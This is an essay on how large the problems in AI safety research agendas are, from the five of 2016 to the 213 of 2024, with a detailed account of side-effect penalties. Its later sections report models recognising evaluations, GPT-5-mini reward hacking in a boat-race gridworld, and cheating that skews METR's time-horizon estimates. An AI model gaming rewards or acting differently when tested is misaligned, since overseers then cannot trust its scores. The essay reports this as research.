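# The size of problem statements in AI safety research agendas

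## AI safety agendas and the problems they list

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems cause harm and how to prevent it. Most of the work is in computer science, though lawyers, social scientists and philosophers also contribute. People in the field regularly publish research agendas, which list problems they want researchers to work on. These problems, or entries, range in size from an entire class of failures to a question that one doctoral student could take on. Entry size differs so much between agendas that one well-known list has five entries and another has more than 200.

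Research agendas also differ in what they count as safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) covers accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini et al., 2021) defines the field more broadly, as any machine-learning research that aims to make adoption of the technology more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and rare, extreme events.

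The later *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) divides the subject more finely, defining alignment, safety and assurance separately. A system is aligned if it is "trying" to behave as its developer intends, and safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harms. Assurance is any way of providing evidence that a system is aligned or safe. An aligned system can still do damage, either because it lacks the ability to do what its developer wants or because the developer wants something harmful. The paper's definition of safety excludes intentional harm, although deliberate misuse is one of the challenges it lists.

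Two agendas from 2026 differ widely in scope. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, whose lead writers were Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, covers technical research that makes AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful. It excludes AI policy research and narrow systems such as self-driving cars. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), starts from the processes organisations use to identify, assess and reduce risks, so many of its entries concern standards, audits and release decisions.

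### Some machine-learning terms

Most entries assume some knowledge of machine learning. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. In machine learning, a computer adjusts a large set of internal numbers, called weights, until the system's outputs fit a set of examples or earn a high score. This process is called training. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that because nobody writes the rules a trained system follows, the causes of its errors are hard to locate, and short patches to the code cannot remove all of its errors.

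An objective function is a formula that scores how well a system is doing, and training changes the system's weights to improve that score. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting in an environment and observing the results, the objective function is usually based on a reward function, which assigns points to what happens. A designer who wants a game-playing program to win might reward it for each point it scores in the game. If some trick earns points without winning, the program can learn to use that trick instead of learning to win.

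A large language model (LLM) learns from vast amounts of text to predict which words come next, and can then answer questions or write code. An AI agent, today often an LLM with access to software tools, plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human oversight.

An evaluation tests what a system can do or tends to do, and a benchmark is a standardised evaluation for comparing systems. Researchers also study evaluations themselves, because a good result in the laboratory may not carry over to real-world use. One recent difficulty is that some models can recognise when they are being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* includes the example of Anthropic's LLM Claude 4.6. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the model often stated that it was being tested, and concluded that its own tests could not provide reliable evidence that the model was aligned.

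Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour, often by examining what happens inside the model. The main worry is that an explanation may be unfaithful, meaning that people find it convincing but it doesn't match what the model computes.

### What an agenda is for

Other disciplines have long used lists of open problems, and Ziosi and colleagues cite the mathematician David Hilbert's 1900 list as a precedent. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote one for AI because, they said, researchers recognise that safety is important but often do not know which problems to tackle first or how to make progress on them. Ziosi and colleagues add that standards bodies, companies and governments are all drafting guidance on AI risk at once, and that without a shared account of what remains unsolved, they may duplicate each other's work or build on mistaken assumptions.

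In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate areas of research on AI reliability and security. They argue that without a published ranking, funders and newcomers may put their resources into the most visible laboratories and the prevailing lines of work, and crowd out research that would do more good.

Authors list problems for different reasons. Anwar and colleagues chose challenges they considered foundational, meaning that it would be very difficult to assure the safety of LLMs without overcoming them, and gave priority to those that were not speculative. The Alignment Project, an international fund of over £15 million, concentrates on areas that its organisers think the field underrates. A topic could be missing from the fund's list because the organisers thought it unimportant or because they thought it already had plenty of attention.

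### Who reads agendas

AI safety agendas are often written primarily for students and other newcomers. Anwar and colleagues say that their main purpose is to help junior researchers, or researchers new to the area, find promising directions. They expect readers of the technical chapters to know roughly as much as a first-year graduate student. The main text is about 100 pages long, but each challenge can be read on its own. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, took a similar approach in a 2025 guide, which gives newcomers links to hundreds of papers and posts and about a hundred example projects.

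Established researchers use agendas to look for problems close to their own, and some authors write them for disciplines other than computer science. Anwar and colleagues, for example, list other fields that could help with the challenges in their sociotechnical chapter, which covers how LLMs affect society and the rules that govern them.

Funders also write agendas, and the problems they list are close to an entry condition for applicants. Open Philanthropy (2025) described 21 research areas for its call for proposals, starring its favourites and marking others with a dagger to warn that proposals on them would face a high bar. *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, is less restrictive. Its questions are guidance rather than a complete list, and Schmidt Sciences will consider a proposal that matches none of them word for word if it clearly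 advances the scientific objective of a section.

In *Our priority research areas*, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asks for projects that address either of two even broader challenges: preventing AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even if the systems attempt them, and designing systems that do not attempt such actions. Much AI safety research would fit under one or the other.

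Lists of technical topics are less useful to governments, so some agendas organise their problems by policy area or by who could act on them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* regroups its priorities under seven policy areas, including cyber misuse, child safety and mental health, with references back to the technical sections. An official who deals with child safety can follow these to the passages on filtering abuse material out of training data. Ziosi and colleagues instead list who is best placed to act on each entry. For a question about how to stop companies from gaming the categories in AI regulation, they name standards developers, product certification bodies and intergovernmental organisations.

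Some entries suit only one kind of reader. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society on how to protect AI systems against theft, sabotage and attack. One of the resulting priorities is a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets, which no student or private funder could adopt. Several of the authors work for, or hold shares in, companies that sell the kind of security services the agenda recommends. They disclose this, and had independent reviewers check whether the recommendations favoured those interests.

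### Six agendas side by side

The table lists six agendas from the past ten years. For each one, it gives the number of entries at each level, from broadest to finest, and how the agenda describes an entry's size or readiness.

| Agenda | Year | Authors | Entries at each level | How the authors describe an entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | 2016 | 6 | 5 problems | A practical problem, though often a general one, "ready for experimentation today" |
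| Hendrycks and colleagues, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* | 2021 | 4 | 4 problems, with narrower areas below them (2 under robustness, 3 under monitoring) | A problem "ready for research", with directions to start or continue in the next few years |
| Anwar and colleagues, *Foundational Challenges* | 2024 | 42 | 3 categories, 18 challenges, more than 200 research questions | A research question is roughly the size of a graduate thesis |
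| O'Brien and colleagues, *Expert Survey* | 2025 | 8 | 20 categories, 105 sub-areas | An area in which experts can judge what an extra $10 million over two years would achieve |
| Ziosi and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* | 2026 | Many, from 16 organisations and research centres | 5 stages, 14 steps, 39 open problems | An unresolved issue, with its type and the people who should act |
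| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* | 2026 | More than 100 contributors | 4 areas, 13 sections | A research problem "of top priority" |

In the last column, only the description from Anwar and colleagues refers to an amount of work. They qualify it by saying that many of their questions can be approached in several ways and could easily take more than one thesis to study. The $10 million in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues is the sum that experts had to imagine spending on each area, not an estimate of what it would cost to resolve.

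Terms such as "problem" and "challenge" refer to different levels in different agendas. A "problem" in the 2021 agenda is one of four parts of the whole field. An "open problem" in the agenda of Ziosi and colleagues is one of 39 questions about risk management, several levels below those four parts. A "challenge" is one of 18 in the agenda of Anwar and colleagues, but one of two in the British institute's agenda.

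The six counts in the table are also not independent. O'Brien and colleagues drew their initial categories mainly from Anwar and colleagues, limited them to technical research, and then revised the list after conversations with about 15 experts, who suggested additions and removals. They acknowledge that their own judgement shaped the result. Some agendas share authors. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote the 2016 and 2021 agendas, and Stephen Casper worked on the 2024 survey and both 2026 agendas.

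Ziosi and colleagues warn that a long list of problems under one heading does not mean that the heading matters more. They found many open problems in areas where researchers had made substantial progress, because that progress had revealed the difficulties. Where they found few, they suspect that nobody yet understands the area well enough to identify its problems.

### Three questions about size

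Differences of this kind matter once somebody tries to use an agenda, and they give rise to three questions.

Actionability is the degree to which a given person or body can tell from an entry in an agenda what to do next, with what resources, and how to recognise success. A doctoral student and a government fund with £15 million may need entries of very different sizes, and smaller entries may not always be easier to act on.

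Two entries are comparable if a reader can place them on one scale for a stated purpose, such as dividing a budget. The next question is whether this is still possible when one entry covers a quarter of the field and the other covers a single thesis.

Experts have rated and ranked the problems on several AI safety lists, and funders may act on the results. But someone first had to decide where each problem began and ended, and the same experts might have produced a different order if those boundaries had been different.

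## What the size of a problem statement means

People who call one research problem bigger than another may mean that it covers more, would take more work, stands higher in an agenda's list of headings, or leaves more open about what would count as success. These measures often agree, but they disagree often enough that treating them as one causes trouble when somebody tries to count or compare problems.

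### Four measures of size

An entry's coverage is the range of systems and failures it applies to. Anwar and colleagues ask how to prevent leaks of system prompts, the hidden instructions a company gives an LLM before the user types anything. This question covers one failure in one kind of system. Robustness to distributional shift, one of the five problems from Amodei and colleagues, covers any trained system that meets conditions unlike those in its training. Their examples include a speech recogniser that fails on noisy recordings, a medical program that gives a wrong diagnosis with high confidence, and a controller that overloads a power grid because it misestimates how much electricity a region needs.

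An entry can also cover few kinds of system but many failures. Safe exploration, another of the five, applies only to systems that learn by trying things out, but the failures range from a helicopter flying into the ground to a cleaning robot putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

Work is the research time and money it would take to resolve an entry. It can vary greatly even under one heading. Scalable oversight, for example, is the problem of training a system when it is impractical for people to check its results every time. Amodei and colleagues suggest starting with a textbook exercise in which a program learns to balance a pole on a moving cart, and hiding the reward in all but a random 10% of attempts. They think success "should be quite likely". In the same paragraph, they also propose robot locomotion or industrial control with people providing the rewards directly, which would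 take far more work.

An entry's position is the number of levels above and below it in its agenda, and it depends entirely on how the authors arranged the document. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed distributional shift as one of its main problems in 2016. In the 2021 agenda from Hendrycks and colleagues, it appears among the suggested directions for handling rare events, which is one of two areas under robustness. It was now two levels below the main headings, although the difficulty was much the same.

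Precision is how exactly an entry specifies success. Amodei and colleagues propose a speech recogniser that "knows when it is uncertain". Researchers would train it on a standard dataset, then test it on noisy and accented speech. It may make mistakes on the new recordings, but its confidence must match its accuracy, a property called calibration, and it must do no worse than before on the original data. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example that when a calibrated model predicts a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time.

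Other entries have no such test. Anwar and colleagues ask for the right way to conceptualise an LLM's capabilities, and a reader could not say in advance what would settle the question. Their interpretability challenge has a partial test. They mention faithful explanations that account for at least 95% of the variation in a model's behaviour on tasks of some complexity, but they do not specify the tasks.

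Entries at the same level of one agenda can differ widely on the other measures. The lowest level of the 2024 survey includes both the question about leaked system prompts and the question of who owns the data that an LLM creates. Anwar and colleagues meant each question to be roughly the size of a dissertation, but ownership affects every user of every LLM, in every legal system. They call the ownership question arguably one of the most critical in governance, because the answer bears on who is responsible for harmful outputs and who may profit from useful ones.

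### Difficulty, abstraction and concreteness

A small problem can be very hard. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Alfred Kempe's peer-reviewed proof went unchallenged for years before somebody found a flaw. A correct proof came a century after his attempt.

They also give an example from self-driving cars. A stop sign may be tilted, partly hidden or printed on a shirt, and a car should ignore one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. In 2021 they described such rare road situations as a "decades-long challenge", although recognising a stop sign is a very narrow task.

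Difficulty also differs from the amount of work. Labelling a million sentences as toxic or harmless takes a lot of time, but the people doing it know how to proceed. A difficult problem is one that competent researchers may well fail to solve, often because it requires a new idea. Some broad entries are not especially difficult. Anwar and colleagues ask which existing regulations and institutions, national and international, could govern the uses of LLMs. This question covers nearly everything that people do with LLMs, but a team of lawyers could probably produce a serviceable answer within a year or two.

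Abstraction is how far an entry's wording is from particular systems and events. One question in the 2024 survey is whether researchers can define a symbolic programming language with exactly the same expressive power as a transformer, the design behind most LLMs. This question is highly abstract but very narrow. Another question, how to help workers who lose their jobs to LLMs move to other sectors, is concrete even though the problem could affect whole economies.

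*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* uses "concrete" to describe problems that researchers could start experimenting on, which are not necessarily small. It introduces negative side effects with a robot that has to move a box across a room. A vase of water is in the robot's path, and because the robot earns points only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The general problem is that an objective which mentions one aspect of the environment implicitly treats everything else as unimportant. The vase could equally be an electrical socket or a wall, and no designer could list everything that a robot should leave alone. So the problem is broad and its definition is rather abstract, but anyone can picture an instance of it, and the paper describes a simple experiment with blocks and vases. Anwar and colleagues also call their research questions concrete, and most of those are far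 smaller.

### Five problems and two hundred questions

The "five problems" in the 2016 document are its main headings, and the "more than 200 questions" in the 2024 document are its lowest level, so the roughly fortyfold difference does not measure how much the list of open problems in AI safety grew. The table compares the two documents level by level.

| Level | Amodei and colleagues (2016) | Anwar and colleagues (2024) |
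|---|---|---|
| Broad groups | 3 sources of failure | 3 categories |
| Main headings | 5 problems | 18 challenges |
| Next level down | 32 approaches | About 107 subchallenges |
| Lowest level | 5 sets of proposed experiments | 213 research questions |

The count of approaches includes each one that has its own bullet point or run-in heading, with five for side effects, ten for reward hacking, six for scalable oversight, six for safe exploration and five for distributional shift. The subchallenges are the numbered subsections of the survey. The 213 questions are those on Anwar and colleagues' website: 67 on the scientific understanding of LLMs, 63 on development and deployment, and 83 on sociotechnical challenges. The published version has eight questions about in-context learning (an LLM's ability to pick up a task from the text of a prompt), while the website has seven.

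The survey has 3.6 times as many main headings as the 2016 paper and about 3.3 times as many entries one level down. The rest of the fortyfold difference comes from the survey's research questions, which have no real equivalent in the 2016 paper. The closest equivalent is the paragraph of suggested experiments at the end of each problem, and several of these paragraphs contain more than one experiment.

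Part of the remaining gap exists because the two papers cover different subjects. Amodei and colleagues mention privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as related problems but leave them out of their five, while the survey has entries on all of them. Without its sociotechnical category, which includes most of the material on policy and misuse, the survey would have 13 challenges and about 76 subchallenges, roughly two and a half times as many as the 2016 paper at each level. That version would still include security and interpretability, so the comparison is not exact.

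The levels also differ in kind. An approach in the 2016 paper is usually a candidate solution, such as capping the reward a system can earn, while a subchallenge in the survey is usually part of the difficulty, such as users' overreliance on LLMs. For reward hacking, Amodei and colleagues also list six ways it can arise, including feedback loops and goals the system can only partly observe. These are closer to subchallenges, but the paper has no such list for its other four problems.

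Even the count of 32 depends on how the approaches are divided. Four of the six approaches to oversight are variants of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the system sees its reward only some of the time. Counting those four as one would reduce the total to 29.

### Ten problems that are larger than four

A longer list may also have larger entries. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) reviews the problems chosen by AI2050, a research programme funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt. The programme asks people to imagine that it is 2050 and AI has been hugely beneficial, and to work out which problems somebody must have solved. The ten include developing more capable systems, dealing with economic and geopolitical disruption, and managing AI's effects on people's philosophical outlook.

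The second problem covers the safety, security, robustness and performance of AI systems, and any other failing that could hurt people or make the public distrust the technology. It is large by all four measures because it applies to almost every AI system, has a deadline decades away, is at the top level of its list and includes no test of success. Leech and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone will have perfected the traditional methods of software security by 2050, which are only one part of the problem.

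Leech and colleagues name four main approaches to AI safety: systemic safety, monitoring, robustness and alignment. The 2021 list from Hendrycks and colleagues gives the same names to its four problems. Leech and colleagues discuss the first three under their second hard problem and leave alignment for the third, so their list of ten covers in two entries what the 2021 list covers in four. Their list is longer because it covers much more than AI safety. Readers can tell little about the size of a list's entries from their number unless they also know how much the list covers.

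The two lists match only approximately, because the authors use the same names for different things. Hendrycks and colleagues use "systemic safety" to mean using machine learning against wider risks to how people handle AI systems, such as cyberattacks. Leech and colleagues use it to mean running AI on trustworthy software in a secure environment, with attention to the social setting in which people use the AI.

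Hendrycks and colleagues' 2021 list puts calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs under monitoring, while Leech and colleagues' *Ten Hard Problems* puts both under robustness. Monitoring in *Ten Hard Problems* is mostly interpretability, but the 2021 list also includes anomaly detectors, honest outputs and the search for hidden functions. A measure of how much work had gone into robustness would therefore differ between the two lists, even if it used the same set of papers.

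Leech and colleagues add that alignment can be seen as a kind of robustness problem, since a system has to carry its intended goals into new situations. If they had arranged their review that way, the entire 2021 list would have fitted inside one of their ten entries.

### Can problems be counted?

All these figures depend on how the authors chose to divide up problems, and a field may have no definite number of them. Philosophers of science argued about this in response to Larry Laudan's book *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). According to *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*, Laudan held that science aims to solve empirical and conceptual problems, and that a theory's effectiveness depends on how many it solves and how important they are. Empirical problems are about the natural world, while conceptual problems are faults in theories themselves, such as contradictions. Laudan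 also counted the difficulties a theory creates against it.

Such a calculation requires a way to tell where one problem ends and the next begins. For example, Newton's theory of gravity explains the tides, which could count as one solved problem or as one for every harbour in the world. Critics objected that Laudan had no general rule for deciding. In *Some Problems About Solving Problems*, Hugh Mellor pointed out that cooks and Zen masters solve problems too, and that any action can be seen as solving one, "if only how to pass the time".

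Scientists may not prefer the theory with fewer problems, even when the count is clear. According to *Laudan's Problem Solving Model* (1993), chemists between 1840 and 1885 preferred Justus von Liebig's theory of acids, which had three major conceptual problems, to Antoine Lavoisier's, which had only one. Lavoisier thought that oxygen made acids acidic, so he could not explain why compounds that contain none, such as hydrogen chloride, are acids. Laudan's theory takes the importance of problems into account, so a defender could reply that Lavoisier's one problem mattered more than Liebig's three together. But then the judgement of importance explains the chemists' choice far better than the count does.

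The best defence of Laudan is that he can compare theories without an absolute count of problems. If one theory solves every problem that its rival solves, and others besides, it stays ahead however anyone divides the list. Laudan also told his critics, in *Philosophy of Progress* (1981), that his central concern was whether science is as he described it, while theirs was whether it ought to be. If his account is a description, historians can divide problems as the scientists of the time did, so that whatever chemists in 1850 treated as a single problem counts as one.

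Either defence is hard to apply to AI safety agendas. The 2024 survey covers governance and economic effects, which the five problems of 2016 do not, but it has no challenge or subchallenge devoted to safe exploration, which is one of those five, so neither list contains the other. Researchers also classify calibration differently, which shows that they do not share a set of divisions an observer could adopt.

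In *What Is a Problem That We May Solve It?* (1981), Thomas Nickles defines a problem as all the constraints on its solution plus the demand to find that solution. By this definition, two entries state the same problem if they place the same constraints on a solution, whatever their wording or position in an agenda.

Attempts to penalise side effects show how constraints build up. Amodei and colleagues begin with a penalty, d(sᵢ, s₀), for the distance between the environment's present state, sᵢ, and its initial state, s₀. A robot given this penalty would resist every change, including those that people make, so the penalty must count only the changes that the robot causes. They suggest comparing the future under the robot's actual behaviour with the future if it had done nothing. But a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may cause an accident, so the behaviour used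 for comparison must itself be safe. In Nickles's terms, each new constraint produces a different problem, although all the versions fit under the heading "avoiding negative side effects".

A headline problem is better understood as a family of problems than as one very large problem, because it includes few constraints and researchers who take it up have to supply the rest. Two groups could both claim to be working on side effects, for example, while looking for solutions that have little in common.

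One objection to this account is that researchers seldom know all the constraints when they begin. If the constraints make up the problem, researchers do not fully know what problem they are working on, and two teams with slightly different requirements are working on different problems. The number of problems would also rise each time somebody thought of another condition. A defender of Nickles can give up on an exact count and answer that two problems may be more or less alike. If two versions share most of their constraints, a solution to one will probably help with the other, and readers of an agenda often want to know whether it will.

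In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called the problems of public policy "wicked", in contrast to "tame" problems such as those in chess or mathematics. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, and planners can never be sure that they have finished solving it. It can also be seen as a symptom of a higher-level problem. Street crime, for instance, may be a symptom of poverty, poor opportunities or moral decay, depending on which explanation the analyst favours.

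Rittel and Webber argued that there are no logical grounds for choosing the level at which to tackle such a problem. A broader formulation is harder to act on, but treating only the symptoms may leave the cause in place or make it harder to remove. They recommended working at as high a level as possible.

The same thing can happen with an entry that seems technical. Anwar and colleagues place leaked system prompts under the lack of reliable privilege levels, meaning that an LLM cannot be trusted to put its developer's instructions above other text it reads. That problem is part of their challenge on jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are attacks that use a model's input to get round its restrictions or take control of it. A regulator might define the problem more broadly still and blame competition between companies, which Hendrycks and colleagues say may push developers to take shortcuts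 on safety. An engineer could work on the first of these problems and a legislature on the last without either making a logical mistake.

Leech and colleagues ask whether their hard problems are wicked, and conclude that there is hope for partial solutions to suitably sharpened versions. They note, for example, that systems can increasingly detect inputs unlike their training data and so fail safely. Detecting such inputs is a much smaller problem than robustness, and researchers can test whether they have solved it. They would still not know how many other sharpened versions they need to solve before they can call the original problem solved.

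A stronger reply to Rittel and Webber is that evidence can favour one level over another even if logic cannot. Amodei and colleagues consider having each designer correct side effects separately for each task, but they prefer to look for a general solution because the same side effects are bad in many tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so a penalty learned in one job might be useful in the other. Researchers can test this by training a system on one set of tasks and trying the learned penalty on new ones. If it repeatedly failed to transfer, they would have good reason to tackle side effects one task at a time.

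## Broad problem statements: the five problems of 2016

Amodei and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley illustrated all five problems with one fictional robot that cleans an office. They sorted the problems by where in a system's development something goes wrong.

The designer may have chosen the wrong objective, which can lead to negative side effects or reward hacking. A side effect occurs when the robot cleans the office but breaks a vase along the way. Reward hacking can occur if the designer rewards the robot for seeing no mess. The robot might then disable its own vision and leave the office dirty, or hide from people who could point out new messes.

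The problem of scalable oversight arises when the designer knows the right objective but finds it impractical to check often. For example, a cleaning robot should throw away a sweet wrapper but put aside a stray phone. It could ask people whether they have lost anything, but they will not want to answer that about every object on the floor.

The robot may also have the correct objective and still behave badly because of how it learns. Problems of this kind include safe exploration, where a robot might stick a wet mop in an electrical outlet while experimenting, and robustness to distributional shift, where a robot might use methods it learned in an office on a factory floor.

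The five problems still overlap somewhat under this rule. A designer who cannot check the robot's work thoroughly has to train it on signals that are easier to measure, such as whether any dirt is visible. These signals are easier to hack and less likely to register a broken vase. Safe exploration also depends on oversight. One way to explore safely is to have a person approve risky actions, but a robot may take too many of them, or act too fast, for anyone to judge.

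### Why the authors called them concrete

In 2016, much of the public discussion of AI accidents was about superintelligent machines. Amodei and colleagues thought invoking such scenarios was unnecessary and led to imprecise speculation. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), the blog post announcing their paper, said that concerns should be grounded in real machine-learning research. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) called the problems "very practical" and said some were already being added to OpenAI Gym, the company's toolkit for reinforcement learning.

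"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" aimed to pose problems that were ready for experiment and mattered for current systems. It predicted that all five would become more important as designers used reinforcement learning more, put agents in more complex environments and gave them more autonomy.

Some of the five problems were more ready for experiments than others. Safe exploration already had a large literature, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes it as probably the most studied of the five. The paper reports much less earlier work on side effects and reward hacking, and calls its own suggestions for these two problems preliminary.

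### Side effects, from heading to experiment

The simplest penalty for side effects, the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the current state and the initial state, makes a robot resist every change to its surroundings, whatever the cause.

As a remedy, Amodei and colleagues proposed comparing the robot's actual policy (its rule for choosing actions) with a passive baseline policy, π_null. Because doing nothing is not always safe, they also considered a baseline that is known to be safe but performs the task poorly.

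The result also depends on how the designer describes the world. A spinning fan counts as constantly changing if the description records the position of its blades, but not if it records only that the fan is on.

Another approach is to penalise influence, so that the robot does not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it has no plans for the water. One candidate measure is empowerment, roughly how much information an agent's actions can carry about the future state of its environment. But a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit, because the agent can either press it or not. A robot penalised for empowerment might also smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

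In the paper's toy experiment with blocks and vases, the vases would be in different places each time, and the agent would have to learn to avoid them without anyone telling it to. Researchers could then move to real environments, and eventually test whether what the agent had learned carried over to totally new applications.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of such toy worlds, built at the AI company DeepMind. Each is a small room made of squares, with a reward the agent can see and a hidden score for whether it behaved as the designer wanted. In the side-effects room, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, and it can't be moved out again. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the room, this route earns 45 visible points but only 35 hidden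 ones, while a short detour earns 43 of each. Leike and colleagues tested two then-recent reinforcement-learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, and neither solved the set satisfactorily.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separated the penalty into two choices that researchers had tended to make together. At each step the agent receives

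r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

where r is the reward for the task, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, an agent will walk round a vase, which costs it a little time, but will still break eggs to make an omelette.

They tested the choice of baseline in a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the initial state, so an agent penalised for departures from that state may take the dish off the belt. They called this behaviour interference. The test checks for the problem raised in the objection to d(sᵢ, s₀).

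A baseline in which the agent has done nothing since the start removes that incentive but creates another. Suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so after collecting its reward the agent puts the vase back on the belt to return to the baseline. This is called offsetting. To prevent it, a stepwise baseline uses what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action, with a forecast added to catch delayed effects.

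The other choice is how to measure deviation. A penalty for making the baseline unreachable is the same whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

S is the set of all states, and R(x; s) is how easily the agent can reach state s from state x. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can reach s from x and 0 if it cannot. In a room with 100 possible states, an action that makes five of them unreachable then has a penalty of 0.05, and one that makes 50 unreachable has a penalty of 0.5. Pushing the box into a corner makes more states unreachable than pushing it aside, so its penalty is larger. Attainable utility preservation, a related method by Alexander Turner and colleagues, measures changes in how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals.

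In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) started from the observation that side effects matter because people may later want to use the same room for something else. They gave the agent an extra reward for remaining able to complete possible future tasks, and used a baseline to exclude tasks that would have become impossible anyway. The table shows the average number of unwanted actions per episode.

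| Extra reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box in corner | Two boxes, two coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For staying able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last method did well everywhere, but these results come from exact calculations in tiny worlds. In a room with three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory. A neural network that approximated it caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no extra reward. Agents in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a more complex test environment from the Partnership on AI, performed their tasks well but tended to cause large side effects.

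In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues also withdrew their support for the stepwise baseline. They imagined an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping, letting in wind that will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door and gains nothing by closing the door afterward. They recommended going back to a baseline that runs from the start of the episode, and left how to choose the baseline policy to future work.

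In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans pointed out that closing the door is also offsetting, but of a desirable kind. They considered the problem unsolved because the available baselines either removed all offsetting or permitted the bad kind along with the good. They also noted that doing nothing is a terrible baseline for a system driving a car on a motorway. In an environment where small actions have large, unpredictable effects, a strong penalty stops the agent from acting at all, while a weak one allows real damage.

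By 2026, researchers were applying these ideas to LLM agents. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted Turner's penalty so that several weaker overseers can keep a stronger agent close to a cautious default action. Their guarantee holds only if sufficiently cautious behaviour eventually prevents harm, which is not true of the car on the motorway. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* turns five of the gridworlds into office tasks such as a database migration. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes POLAR, a guard that stops an agent from using a software tool when the action would be hard to reverse.

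The original test is still useful for LLMs. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four LLMs on text versions of the gridworlds. In the room with the box, the models' hidden scores were between 6.4 and 9.5 points below their visible ones. Taking the corner route lowers the hidden score by 10 points, so they probably took it most of the time. The models were not told that the box mattered, but the aim of the 2016 experiment was for an agent to avoid damage that nobody had mentioned. Researchers can measure side effects much better than they could in 2016, but they still have no general rule for choosing the baseline.

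### What became of the other four

Reward hacking is still known by that name and is now a practical problem for people who test AI systems. Çağatan and Zhao's clearest example is a boat race in which an agent earns points for following arrows around a circuit. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto an arrow and back off it, and continued after writing in its reasoning that it was going back and forth. Çağatan and Zhao considered whether the models had not understood the task. When they told one model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. A version of the same model that reasons at length before acting scored 48.42 without that instruction.

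They also trained smaller models on some of the rooms. The visible scores rose, but the hidden scores stayed flat or fell because the models settled on the first strategy that earned reward.

Reward hacking can also spoil measurements of what a model can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. In June 2026, METR reported that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the model's cheating. METR did not consider these figures robust, but they differ at least 23-fold solely because of how it treated one of the five problems.

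Scalable oversight has also kept its name, but its meaning has shifted. In 2016 the difficulty was that people lack the time to check everything. Overman and Bayati define it as reliably supervising systems that may be more capable than their evaluators. Unlimited time would have solved the 2016 problem for the cleaning robot, but it might not help a person spot a flaw in a proof they cannot follow.

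Distributional shift, which Hendrycks and colleagues put under robustness in 2021, still causes failures. In a gridworld designed to test it, agents must get past lava to reach a goal. The four models Çağatan and Zhao tested had average scores between −54.67 and −6.54, when the maximum is about 40. But nobody had trained these models on an earlier version of the room, so there was no clear shift from training to test. GPT-5-mini sometimes misjudged whether it was level with the gap in the lava, which may just be a mistake in reading a text map.

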